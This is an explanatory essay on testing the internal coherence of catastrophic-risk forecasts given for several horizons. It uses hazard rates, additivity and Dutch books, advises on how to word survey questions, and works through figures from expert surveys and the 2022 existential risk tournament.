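# Checking the internal coherence of catastrophic risk forecasts across several time horizons

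## Cumulative probabilities, hazard rates and the rules of coherence

A catastrophic risk forecast estimates the chance that a very destructive event, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, happens by a stated date, called a horizon. Forecasters often give estimates for several horizons at once, such as 2030, 2050 and 2100. Because a later horizon includes all the time before an earlier one, the estimates constrain each other and together imply a risk for each period between horizons. Checking a forecast for internal coherence means working out these implied risks and looking for estimates that contradict each other. The check doesn't require knowing what actually happens, which is important for catastrophic risks because forecasters can't wait until 2100 to have their estimates scored.

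Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a global catastrophe at 2% within ten years and 5% within thirty years. We can derive the following quantities from these two numbers.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative probability, F(t) | The chance that the event has happened at least once by horizon t | 2% at ten years, 5% at thirty |
| Survival probability, 1 − F(t) | The chance that the event has not happened by then | 98% at ten years, 95% at thirty |
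| Interval probability | The chance, seen from today, that the event first happens between two dates | 3% for years ten to thirty |
| Conditional probability for a later period | The chance that the event happens in a later period, given that it has not happened before it | 3.06% for years ten to thirty |
| Hazard rate | The risk per year at a given time, among worlds where the event has not yet happened | On average 0.20% a year in the first ten years, 0.16% a year in the next twenty |

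The interval probability is the later cumulative probability minus the earlier one, here 5% minus 2%, or 3%. The conditional probability is the interval probability divided by the survival probability at the start of the period, here 3% divided by 98%, or about 3.1%. The two are close in this case only because the early risk is small. If a forecaster gives 50% by ten years and 75% by thirty, the interval probability is 25% and the conditional probability is 50%, so confusing them produces an error of a factor of two.

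The hazard rate comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, introduce it for cancer research as the event rate at a given moment for a patient who has already survived to that moment. Survival over a long period is then a product of survivals over shorter ones. In their lung cancer example, the chance of going 45 days without a relapse is the chance of getting through the first 36 days times the chance of getting from day 36 to day 45. The forecaster's numbers work the same way: 98% times 96.94% is 95%. As Clark and colleagues note, the survival curve and the hazard rate each determine the other. In symbols, with S(t) = 1 − F(t),

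h(t) = −d ln S(t) / dt, and so S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

The hazard rate is the speed at which the logarithm of the survival probability falls, so the average rate over a period is the total fall divided by the number of years. By that calculation, the forecast implies that the yearly risk drops by almost a quarter after the first decade, which the forecaster may not have intended. If the rate had stayed constant, the thirty-year probability would have been 5.9%.

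Clark and colleagues could estimate survival from data on 825 women with ovarian cancer, but a forecaster of global catastrophe can observe only one world. Her hazard rate therefore describes her beliefs. At year twenty, it is the probability she assigns to a catastrophe in the following year, given that none has happened by then. Forecasts at two horizons also give only the average rate over each period, not how the rate changes within it.

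### The rules

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives the standard definition: a list of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution over the possible outcomes produces every number on the list. For forecasts over several horizons, four rules cover most of what this definition requires.

A cumulative probability never falls as the horizon lengthens, because anything that happens within ten years has also happened within thirty. Forecasters may not see this unprompted, so researchers sometimes spell it out. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report on 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts that experts and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 about new nuclear powers and changing borders. The instructions told forecasters that if they saw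 a 10% chance in the next five years, they must give at least 10% for the next ten.

More generally, an event cannot be more likely than a broader event that contains it. If every human extinction counts as a global catastrophe, then extinction within thirty years cannot be more likely than catastrophe within thirty years. The rule about horizons is the special case in which only the date differs.

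The probability for the first ten years plus the interval probability for years ten to thirty must equal the thirty-year probability. This property, additivity, holds for any event divided into parts that cannot both happen, and it is easy to violate. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, describe how one of the three estimated the probabilities of another's possible causes of death: 33% heart failure, 27% cancer, 23% some other disease and 12% an unnatural cause. One of these has to happen, so the probabilities should sum to 100%, but they sum to 95%. Language models make the same kind of error. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), a model gave a 40% probability to a stock's return falling in one range, 38.33% to the adjacent range and 81.67% to the two ranges together, although the two parts sum to 78.33%.

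Finally, conditional answers must multiply correctly. Lindley and colleagues imagine a weather forecaster who gives a 40% chance of rain on the first day and, if the first day is wet, an 80% chance of rain on the second. The chance of rain on both days must then be 32%, so an answer of 20% would contradict the other two. For a catastrophe, the chance of getting through the first ten years without one, multiplied by the chance of disaster in the next twenty given that none has yet occurred, must equal the interval probability for those twenty years.

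In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned ten rules of this sort into automatic tests. Their rules also require that a question and its paraphrase get the same answer, and that the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 100%.

### Why a rising set of horizons always passes

If a forecaster gives only cumulative probabilities, and these never fall as the horizon lengthens, they cannot contradict one another. We can assign the first probability to the first period, each later increase to the period in which it occurs, and the remainder up to 100% to "later or never". These amounts are non-negative and sum to 100%, so they form a probability distribution that reproduces every answer the forecaster gave.

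A forecast of 2% by year ten and 5% by year thirty is coherent. So is 2% and 2%, which implies no risk of the catastrophe between years ten and thirty. A forecast of 2% and 90% is also coherent, and implies an average hazard rate of about 11% a year in the later period, more than fifty times the earlier rate. Someone could believe this odd-looking forecast if they expected a specific and very dangerous technology to arrive in about fifteen years. Whether the implied rates are plausible is a judgement about the world that the rules of probability can't settle.

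A meaningful test of coherence needs questions that overlap, so that the answers already given restrict the answer to a further question. Nau (1981), in *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability*, presents Bruno de Finetti's result that a coherent set of answers generally leaves a range of coherent values for each further question, which may be wide or a single point. The ranges for the forecaster who said 2% and 5% are as follows.

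| Further question | Coherent answers |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe within twenty years? | Anything from 2% to 5% |
| Catastrophe within a hundred years? | Anything from 5% to 100% |
| Human extinction within thirty years? | Anything from 0% to 5% |
| First catastrophe between year ten and year thirty? | Exactly 3% |
| Catastrophe between year ten and year thirty, if none comes before? | 3.06% |

Adding a further horizon is a weak test, since almost any answer will pass if the cumulative probability doesn't fall as the horizon lengthens. Questions about the period between horizons are much more demanding. The forecaster gave 2% by year ten and 5% by year thirty. If she then gives 4% for a first catastrophe between those years, her answers imply 6% by year thirty. If she gives 5% for a catastrophe in that period, conditional on none in the first ten years, they imply 6.9%.

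How incoherent a forecaster appears depends on which questions they had to answer. Andrews and Sarkar point out that adding questions to a set never lowers their measure of incoherence. The scores of a forecaster who answered three cumulative questions and one who also answered the interval and conditional versions are therefore not comparable, and finding no incoherence in the first forecaster's answers is almost no evidence of careful thinking.

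### Why contradictions matter

The classic argument against incoherent probabilities treats them as prices for bets. Suppose a forecaster will buy or sell, at her stated odds, tickets that pay $100 if an event happens. She prices a ticket on a catastrophe in the first ten years at $2, one on a first catastrophe in years ten to thirty at $4, and one on a catastrophe at any time in the thirty years at $5. A bettor sells her the two shorter tickets for $6 and buys the thirty-year ticket from her for $5. If a catastrophe comes within thirty years, she collects $100 on one of her tickets and pays out $100 on the one she sold; if none comes, no ticket pays. Either way she loses $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book, and a forecaster is open to one exactly when her probabilities break the rules of probability. Nau extends the result to conditional probabilities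 by treating them as bets that are called off and refunded if the condition fails.

Taken literally, the argument has obvious weaknesses, especially for a catastrophe that may leave nobody to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists several. The forecaster can decline to bet. A generous bettor could take the opposite side of every ticket and give her a sure gain. Someone who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but not both. A better reading, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, is that the sure loss reveals an existing defect, which is that her valuation depends on how the choice is described. An agency that asks her about the separate periods would plan for a 6% risk, while one that asks about the whole horizon would plan for 5%, though the danger is the same.

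A gap of one percentage point can become very large over long periods. Tetlock and colleagues give the case of a forecaster who sees a 1% chance of nuclear war each year and treats the years as independent. The chance of at least one war in a century is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. The tempting shortcuts of adding or averaging the yearly probabilities give badly wrong answers of 100% and 1%. A forecaster who holds the yearly view and also says 10% for the century contradicts herself by a factor of about six, and a government would presumably act very differently on the two figures. The contradiction depends on her having said 1% for *every* year. If she said it only about the coming year, 10% for the century is coherent and implies much safer years afterwards.

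### Coherence is not accuracy

A forecaster who answers zero to every question about catastrophe is coherent. Their cumulative probabilities never fall as the horizon lengthens, the parts sum to the total, and no bettor can build a Dutch book against them. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point with a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%.

A forecaster who always answers zero is plausible. Tetlock and colleagues' participants had to answer in steps of 10%, with instructions to round down to zero whenever zero was closer, and 65% of all their answers were zero. Anyone who in 1997 gave Pakistan a 0% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power at each of the three horizons (5, 10 and 25 years) passed every test of coherence, even though Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

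Lindley and colleagues separate three ways to test a probability. The first is to compare it with a value computed from theory or estimated from data, where such a value exists. The second is to check calibration, which means that about two-thirds of the events to which a person assigns a probability of two-thirds should happen. The third is to check coherence. A single forecast of a unique event cannot in practice be tested in either of the first two ways, and on its own it is incoherent only if it falls outside the range from 0% to 100%. Coherence is often the only test available now for long-range catastrophe forecasts, so it is worth using, although it shows only whether the probabilities are consistent with one another.

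Coherence and accuracy are still mathematically linked. Forecasting researchers grade probabilities with proper scoring rules, which are penalties that a forecaster can expect to minimise only by reporting what she really believes. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Predd and colleagues proved that under any such rule, for each incoherent set of forecasts there is a coherent set with a lower total penalty whatever happens, and that no coherent set can be beaten in this way. One of their examples can be adapted to time horizons. Suppose one forecaster gives a probability of 95% by ten years and 55% by thirty, which is incoherent, and another gives 60% and 90%. The coherent forecaster has the lower total Brier penalty in every case: 0.17 against 0.205 if the event comes within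 ten years, 0.37 against 1.105 if it comes between ten and thirty years, and 1.17 against 1.205 if it does not come within thirty years.

This result guarantees only that some coherent set beats the incoherent one, and most coherent sets have no such advantage. If no catastrophe comes, the slightly incoherent forecaster who said 2%, 4% and 5% will do far better than a coherent one who said 50%, 10% and 60%.

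Among language models, more coherent forecasters also tend to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues found that, for some of their checks, including the one on conditional probabilities, consistency had a correlation above 0.9 with accuracy across the models they tested, though other checks carried little information. Andrews and Sarkar ranked fifteen models on coherence and on accuracy and got a rank correlation of 0.91. But the questions in these studies were about events a few months away or the next day's stock returns, so the results may not carry over to thirty-year forecasts of catastrophe. The correlation also doesn't show that removing contradictions makes a forecaster better. Paleka and colleagues tried this with a program that adjusts a model's answers to related questions until they are consistent. The answers improved on the rules that the program enforced, but not on other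 rules, and the forecasts became no more accurate. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees a gain only in the total penalty over all the linked questions, so the answer to the question of most interest can still get worse.

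## Writing questions about several horizons

Some contradictions between forecasts come from how the questions are worded. If two questions define a catastrophe slightly differently, or count the years from different dates, a careful forecaster can give answers that look incoherent. Checking the answers against each other is useful only if the questions make clear what the event is and when the period starts and ends.

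### The event and its dates

A pandemic or a nuclear war, unlike human extinction, can happen more than once, so a question about one "between year ten and year thirty" is ambiguous. The forecaster who said 2% by year ten and 5% by year thirty had to give 3% for a *first* catastrophe between those years. For *any* catastrophe then, she can coherently give anything from 3% to 5%, because a catastrophe in the first ten years may be followed by another in the next twenty. Interval questions about recurring events should therefore include the word "first", and cumulative questions should include "at least once".

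The question also needs to set a threshold and a date for the event. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 experts and superforecasters (people who were among the most accurate in earlier tournaments) gave probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100. According to the institute and Rose Hadshar, the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000. The five-year window leaves the date of a catastrophe unclear. If a pandemic starts in 2029 and its death toll passes 10% in 2032, one forecaster may count it as happening by 2030 and another may not.

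A later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), defined a global catastrophe, whatever its cause, as the loss within five years of over a tenth of everyone living when those years began. Read literally, this includes people who die of old age. About 60 million people die each year, so ordinary deaths already kill nearly 4% of the world's population in five years. That share will grow as populations age, and the implied hazard rate would rise with it even if the world became no more dangerous. It's safer to count only deaths from the catastrophe itself.

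Definitions can also change between questions that look alike. XPT forecasters gave the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100. In a follow-up survey, they were asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. Among superforecasters who answered both, the median rose from 0.225% to 1%. The assumption may explain most of this increase, but the follow-up question also didn't require AI to be the cause, so the two answers don't belong in one coherence check.

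The start date matters most when researchers repeat a survey. Both the XPT and the 2026 survey used 2030 as their first horizon, but that was about eight years away for the XPT forecasters and four and a half for the later panel. A forecaster whose view of the yearly risk had not changed should have cut her answer by almost half. If researchers ask about "the next ten years" instead, the length stays the same but the calendar dates move. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Introducing Rolling Question Formats* describes a version of this for events that can recur, such as whether Chinese forces will fire on a foreign vessel in the South China Sea in the next six months. The six months always begin with the following month, so forecasters are in effect answering a new question each month. Consecutive periods overlap by five months, so their probabilities can't simply be added.

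Horizons of 2030, 2050 and 2100 divide the rest of the century into periods of about four, twenty and fifty years. Extra horizons are most useful where the forecaster expects the risk to change, for example around the arrival of a new technology. The last horizon also affects how much forecasters seem to disagree. In Rodriguez and Harris's *#200* (2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, the institute's research director Ezra Karger describes a study of 22 people, some concerned about AI and some sceptical. The concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. Over the next 1,000 years, the two groups gave 40% and 30% to a cluster of bad outcomes from AI that was broader than extinction. The broader cluster probably explains some of the convergence, but much of the disagreement seems to be about timing, which questions that stopped at 2100 would not have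 shown.

Small differences in wording can also affect forecasts. The survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked how likely a milestone was to be achieved "in 1 year? 5 years? 10 years?" Some readers could take "in 10 years" to mean during the tenth year. That ambiguity is fairly harmless for a technical milestone, which stays achieved, but for a war the two readings give very different probabilities. "By 31 December 2050" is clearer. Writers also have to choose whether to ask about surviving to a date or dying by it, and survival surveys suggest that people do not treat the two as equivalent.

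### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

Researchers can fix the years and ask for probabilities, or fix the probabilities and ask for years. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and randomly assigned each to one of these formats (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). One milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance of this after 34 years when the years were fixed, but after 17 when the probabilities were fixed. Fixed years had also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

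Grace and colleagues produced those figures by fitting a curve to each person's three answers and then averaging the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the median answers before any fitting, for this milestone and for the automation of all occupations.

| Milestone | Median answers, fixed probabilities | Median answers, fixed years |
|---|---|---|
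| Machines can do every task | 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20, 90% after 50 | 10% by year 10, 30% by year 20, 50% by year 40 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 10% after 40 years, 50% after 70, 90% after 100 | 0% by year 10, 2% by year 20, 10% by year 50 |

The fitting does not explain the gap for the first milestone, since the raw medians also differ by a factor of two. Reaching 10% after five years implies an average hazard rate of 2.1% a year, and reaching it after ten years implies 1.05%. An analyst who calculated yearly rates from these surveys would get a rate twice as high from one format as from the other. None of the respondents contradicted themselves, because each saw only one format. The random assignment shows that the format changes the answers, but not which format is closer to what people believe or to the truth.

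Changing the description of the event had an even larger effect. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047, but the chance of their doing every occupation did not reach 50% until 2116. Someone who expects machines to do every task can hardly expect them to need another 69 years to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap. They point out that only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that people asked about occupations had first answered questions about particular jobs.

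Some evidence favours fixed probabilities. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble. In the fixed-range format, people divided 100% among five ranges of values. In the fixed-probability format, they gave the values they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys was 0.58 with fixed probabilities and 0.26 with fixed ranges, so fixed probabilities were much better for identifying consistently good forecasters. But some people gave the five values in the wrong order, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign of confusion.

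This advantage probably doesn't apply to catastrophes. A forecaster who thinks there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe ever happening can't name the year in which the chance reaches 10%. Asking about a 1% chance instead helps, but the answers have no upper limit, so a few enormous ones can distort the mean. In Adamczewski's data, the mean answer for a 10% chance of automating every occupation was about 508,000 years, while the median was 40 years. Asking for the probability by fixed years seems better for unlikely events.

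Fixed probabilities work better for an event that forecasters consider likely, or when they are told to assume it happens. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2026 for a smaller harm from AI, one that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by the end of 2050 and, assuming it happens, a 50% chance of happening by 2035. The condition also needs a date, because the overall probability depends on it. If one person gave both answers and "it happens" means by 2050, her overall probability for 2035 is half of 62%, or 31%. If it means *ever*, her probability could be anywhere from 31% to 50%.

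### Extinction with and without a time limit

Grace and colleagues also varied the horizon. They gave each respondent one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Version | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Caused by human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 51% |
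| Caused by future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Taken literally, equal medians with and without the limit would mean that the typical respondent sees no risk after the first hundred years. Some people may believe something close to this, since the same respondents expected very capable AI within decades and might reasonably think that most of the risk falls in that transition. Rounding also partly explains the equal medians, because many people answer 5% or 10% and a modest change in opinion need not move the median. The time limit did seem to have a small effect, since the share who gave at least 10% fell by six percentage points, which is more than chance would usually produce with groups of this size.

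The median probability of extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. This is incoherent, because losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction. People often give higher probabilities to more specific descriptions of a risk, which is a reason to keep the description of the cause identical at every horizon.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, from October 2025, defends giving each person only one version. This design shows how much the wording matters, and it still supports a modest conclusion about the whole group. If the median is 5% within a hundred years, the median for all time should be at least 5%. The design can't show whether any individual would have given the same answer to both questions, because that requires asking the same people both. AI Impacts ran another wave of the survey in 2024, but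 its results were still "coming soon" in October 2025, so all of these figures are from 2023.

### Very small probabilities

A coarse scale can erase the differences that a hazard calculation needs. The XPT superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction from AI were 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. All three round to 0% in whole percentages, although the last is 3,800 times the first. The 10% steps in Tetlock and colleagues' scale lose even more detail.

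Wide bins cause the same trouble at higher probabilities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard a version of the extinction question with no time limit and offered answer ranges such as 40–60%. If the survey had asked about two horizons, someone who put the risk at 42% by 2050 and 58% by 2100 would have ticked the same box twice. Those answers would have suggested no risk after 2050, although her estimates imply a 28% chance of extinction between 2050 and 2100 if it had not happened by 2050.

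Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) list finer response scales as one way to make geopolitical forecasts more accurate. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that people forecasting existential risks need response options that allow fine distinctions among very unlikely events, as well as practice with probabilities below 1%. An open answer box that accepts decimals allows those distinctions, but people who type 1% may still not mean something different from 0.01%.

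How a question is asked can greatly change the answer. In a public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT, 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw ten comparison probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and then answered in the form "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction, to 1 in 15 million, and by a factor of 600,000 for extinction caused by AI, to 1 in 30 million.

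The institute changed the response format and added the comparison list at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A list with examples at one in several million may lead people to give similar numbers, much as a box for percentages may lead them to give whole numbers from 1 to 100. In earlier experiments on unlikely hazards, answers in the form "1 in X" differed greatly from answers in the form "X in 100,000", even when people saw comparison risks, so the format probably matters by itself.

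AI Impacts doubts that the result undermines its own survey. A researcher whose real estimate is 0.0001% but who feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it's hard to read all of those answers as attempts at tiny numbers. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI also gave probabilities similar to or slightly higher than those from researchers who hadn't. These are good reasons to think that AI researchers' 5% doesn't really mean one in a million. They are less helpful for deciding between 5% and 1%, or for interpreting answers from the public.

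Karger concluded in 2024 that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". One way to make progress is to test response formats on events whose probabilities researchers know, as Haase, Renkewitz and Betsch (2013) did with five formats in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*. But a format that did well on such events might still do badly on extinction, where nobody has frequencies to learn from.

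Until there is better evidence, the most important precaution for a coherence check is to use one format at every horizon. If a forecaster answered in percentages for 2050 and in "1 in X" for 2100, the change of format could affect the answers more than any real difference between the periods. Another drawback of "1 in X" is that X has to fall as the horizon lengthens, say from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, so a forecaster who makes it rise may only have got the direction wrong. Forecasters also shouldn't have to convert their answers themselves. In five experiments with proportions below 1%, Cohen, Ferrell and Johnson, in *What Very Small Numbers Mean*, found several biases when people converted between frequencies, decimals and displays of dots. A reasonable compromise is to ask for an open percentage and have the software show the equivalent "1 in X" next to it as the forecaster types.

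### One page or several

If all the horizons are on one page, a forecaster can see that she has given 3% by 2050 and 2% by 2100, and correct the mistake. This makes the forecasts more coherent but gives much less information about how well she understood the task. Anyone who notices that the numbers ought to rise can type 1%, 2% and 3% without thinking about the periods, and the answers will pass a coherence check.

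Asking about each horizon on a separate page, with other topics in between, makes it harder for respondents to give consistent answers by copying earlier ones. It also produces contradictions that have little to do with misunderstanding. Someone who believes that almost all the risk comes before 2050 might say 2% by 2050 and, half an hour later, 1.8% by 2100, because her judgement is a bit noisy. A small reversal like this is weak evidence of confusion, while a drop from 10% to 2% is much stronger evidence.

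I'd expect most surveys to do best with both.

 

Forecasters first answer the question for each horizon on a separate page. They then see all their answers together and can revise them, and the researchers keep both versions. The revised answers are the forecasts to use, and the first answers show how people handle the horizons unaided. This procedure takes forecasters longer, so in a long survey it may make sense to use it with only a random part of the sample.

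The same reasoning applies to when to warn people that cumulative risk cannot fall as the horizon lengthens. If the forecasts are only meant to inform a decision, the warning should come at the start, since avoidable errors are of no use. If the researchers also want to measure how well people understand the rule, it should come between the first answers and the revision. Tetlock and colleagues gave their instruction at the start, so we can't tell from their study how many forecasters would have broken the rule without it.

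The warning should mention that the probability may stay the same. Otherwise, people may raise their forecasts slightly at each horizon just to comply. The warning should also apply only to the cumulative questions. A forecaster can coherently give a lower probability for 2051–2100 than for 2031–2050, so applying the warning to such questions would introduce an error. The rule also doesn't hold for conditions that can reverse, since a country that is a dictatorship in 2040 may be a democracy in 2050.

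### A model question set

The following set is for a survey that opens on 1 January 2027. Forecasters first read this definition:

*A global catastrophe is an event, or a connected series of events, that kills more than 10% of the people alive when it begins, within five years of its beginning. It happens on the day the death toll passes 10%. Count only catastrophes that happen on or after 1 January 2027.*

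The last column gives the coherent answers for someone who says 1%, 5% and 10% at the three horizons. In the 2026 survey, these were the median expert's probabilities of a catastrophe caused by AI, assuming rapid AI progress.

| Question | What it is for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What is the probability that at least one global catastrophe happens by 31 December 2030? | Gives the risk in the near term | 1% |
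| 2. What is the probability that at least one happens by 31 December 2050? | With question 1, gives the implied risk for 2031–2050 | 5% |
| 3. What is the probability that at least one happens by 31 December 2100? | With question 2, gives the implied risk for 2051–2100 | 10% |
| 4. As things look today, what is the probability that the *first* global catastrophe happens between 1 January 2031 and 31 December 2050? | Tests additivity: the answer should be question 2 minus question 1 | 4% |
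| 5. Suppose that no global catastrophe has happened by 31 December 2050. What is the probability that one happens between 1 January 2051 and 31 December 2100? | Tests the conditional rule: the answer should be question 3 minus question 2, divided by 100% minus question 2 | 5.3% |

Questions 4 and 5 each cover one of the two later periods, so the set checks both. They should come after the cumulative questions and on separate pages, without the earlier answers in view.

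Question 5 is a weak test of whether a forecaster understands the condition when the risk is low. If she ignores the condition and subtracts, she will answer 5% instead of 5.3%, and nobody could distinguish that from rounding. A practice question with larger numbers, such as 40% by 2050 and 70% by 2100, is a better test, since subtracting gives 30% and the right answer is 50%.

A large mismatch on question 4 is harder to dismiss. If the forecaster in the example answers 9%, she may have overestimated the period because the question singles it out, missed the word "first", or had a different event in mind. Asking her for a sentence or two of reasoning before she sees her answers side by side makes it easier to tell which.

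## Calculating the implied annual hazard rates

Once a forecaster has given cumulative probabilities for several horizons, one formula gives the average hazard rate in each period. It divides the fall in the logarithm of the survival probability between two horizons, t₁ and t₂, by the number of years between them:

h = ln[(1 − F(t₁)) / (1 − F(t₂))] / (t₂ − t₁).

In the first period, t₁ is the day of the forecast and F(t₁) is zero. For the forecaster who said 2% by year ten and 5% by year thirty, ln(0.98/0.95) is 0.0311. Dividing that by twenty years gives the 0.16% a year mentioned earlier.

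An annual hazard rate h differs slightly from the probability of a catastrophe within a year, which is 1 − exp(−h). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI, gives the example of a hazard rate of 0.01 a month. This adds up to 0.12 over a year, but the probability of a catastrophe is about 11%, because the risk in later months applies only if no catastrophe has happened in the earlier ones. At a hazard rate of 0.16% a year, the rate and the probability both round to 0.160%.

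### When simple division is good enough

Many people would skip the logarithm and divide the increase in probability by the number of years. The table compares the methods for a twenty-year period.

| Cumulative probability at start and end | Simple division | Hazard rate | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 1% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 0% and 10% | 0.50% | 0.53% | 0.53% |
| 0% and 50% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
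| 50% and 75% | 1.25% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| 0% and 90% | 4.5% | 11.5% | 10.9% |

Simple division underestimates the annual hazard rate by a proportion roughly equal to the average of the start and end probabilities, unless those probabilities are very high. For someone who says 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, the result is about 7.5% too low, which is less than the uncertainty from rounding.

For more likely events, simple division can also suggest a trend that isn't there. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the experts' answers about a smaller harm from AI, treated as if one person had given them, imply a 31% chance of it by the end of 2035 and 62% by the end of 2050. The hazard rate is nearly constant, at 3.9% a year up to 2035 and 4.0% afterwards, but simple division gives 3.2% and 2.1%, which makes the danger seem to fall by a third. The second figure is lower only because there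 is a 31% chance that the first event has already happened by the end of 2035.

An average can still hide a lot of variation. The same experts gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happens, comes by 2031. For the first period, this implies a rate of 3.0% a year up to the end of 2031 and 5.1% a year for the next four years. Some risks are also concentrated in single moments. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* distinguishes the danger from the existence of a model of a given capability, which builds up every month, from the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A single training run in 2040 with a 1% chance of catastrophe produces the same average for 2031–2050 as a 0.05% risk in each of those years.

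### The 2022 tournament

The XPT is the best-known source of catastrophe forecasts at several horizons. It ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) describes its four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally saw other teams' forecasts and arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage, and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

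Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. It therefore makes sense to calculate the two groups' rates separately.

The following table gives the median forecasts that Hadshar and the institute published, and the annual hazard rates those forecasts imply. The first period is the 8.17 years from 31 October 2022, when forecasters stopped updating, to the end of 2030. A catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humans within five years. "Natural" covers catastrophes not caused by human activity.

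| Risk | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Rate per year to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.0024% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
| Catastrophe from AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.0012% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
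| Catastrophe from AI | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.043% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Nuclear extinction | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 0.00012% | 0.00045% | 0.0013% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.061% | 0.067% | 0.045% |
| Natural extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% | 0.000049% | 0.000050% | 0.000058% |
| Natural catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% | 0.00032% | 0.00062% | 0.00070% |
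| Extinction, any cause | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.0012% | 0.015% | 0.014% |
| Catastrophe, any cause | Superforecasters | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.11% |

Participants finished making these forecasts in 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so the AI rows in particular reflect views from before then. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions, all short-term, have known outcomes.

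The superforecasters' rate for natural extinction is almost constant, as it should be, since there's no obvious reason for asteroids or supervolcanoes to become more dangerous over the century. This is mildly reassuring evidence that they can forecast coherently across several horizons, even when the probabilities are a few in a million.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about the risk of extinction from AI in the near future, and much less about the risk after 2050 if humanity survived until then. The experts' cumulative probability by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters', but the experts' yearly rate is 200 times the superforecasters' before 2030, 36 times in 2031–2050 and 5.5 times in 2051–2100. The superforecasters' rate keeps rising, while the experts' rate falls by more than a quarter after 2050.

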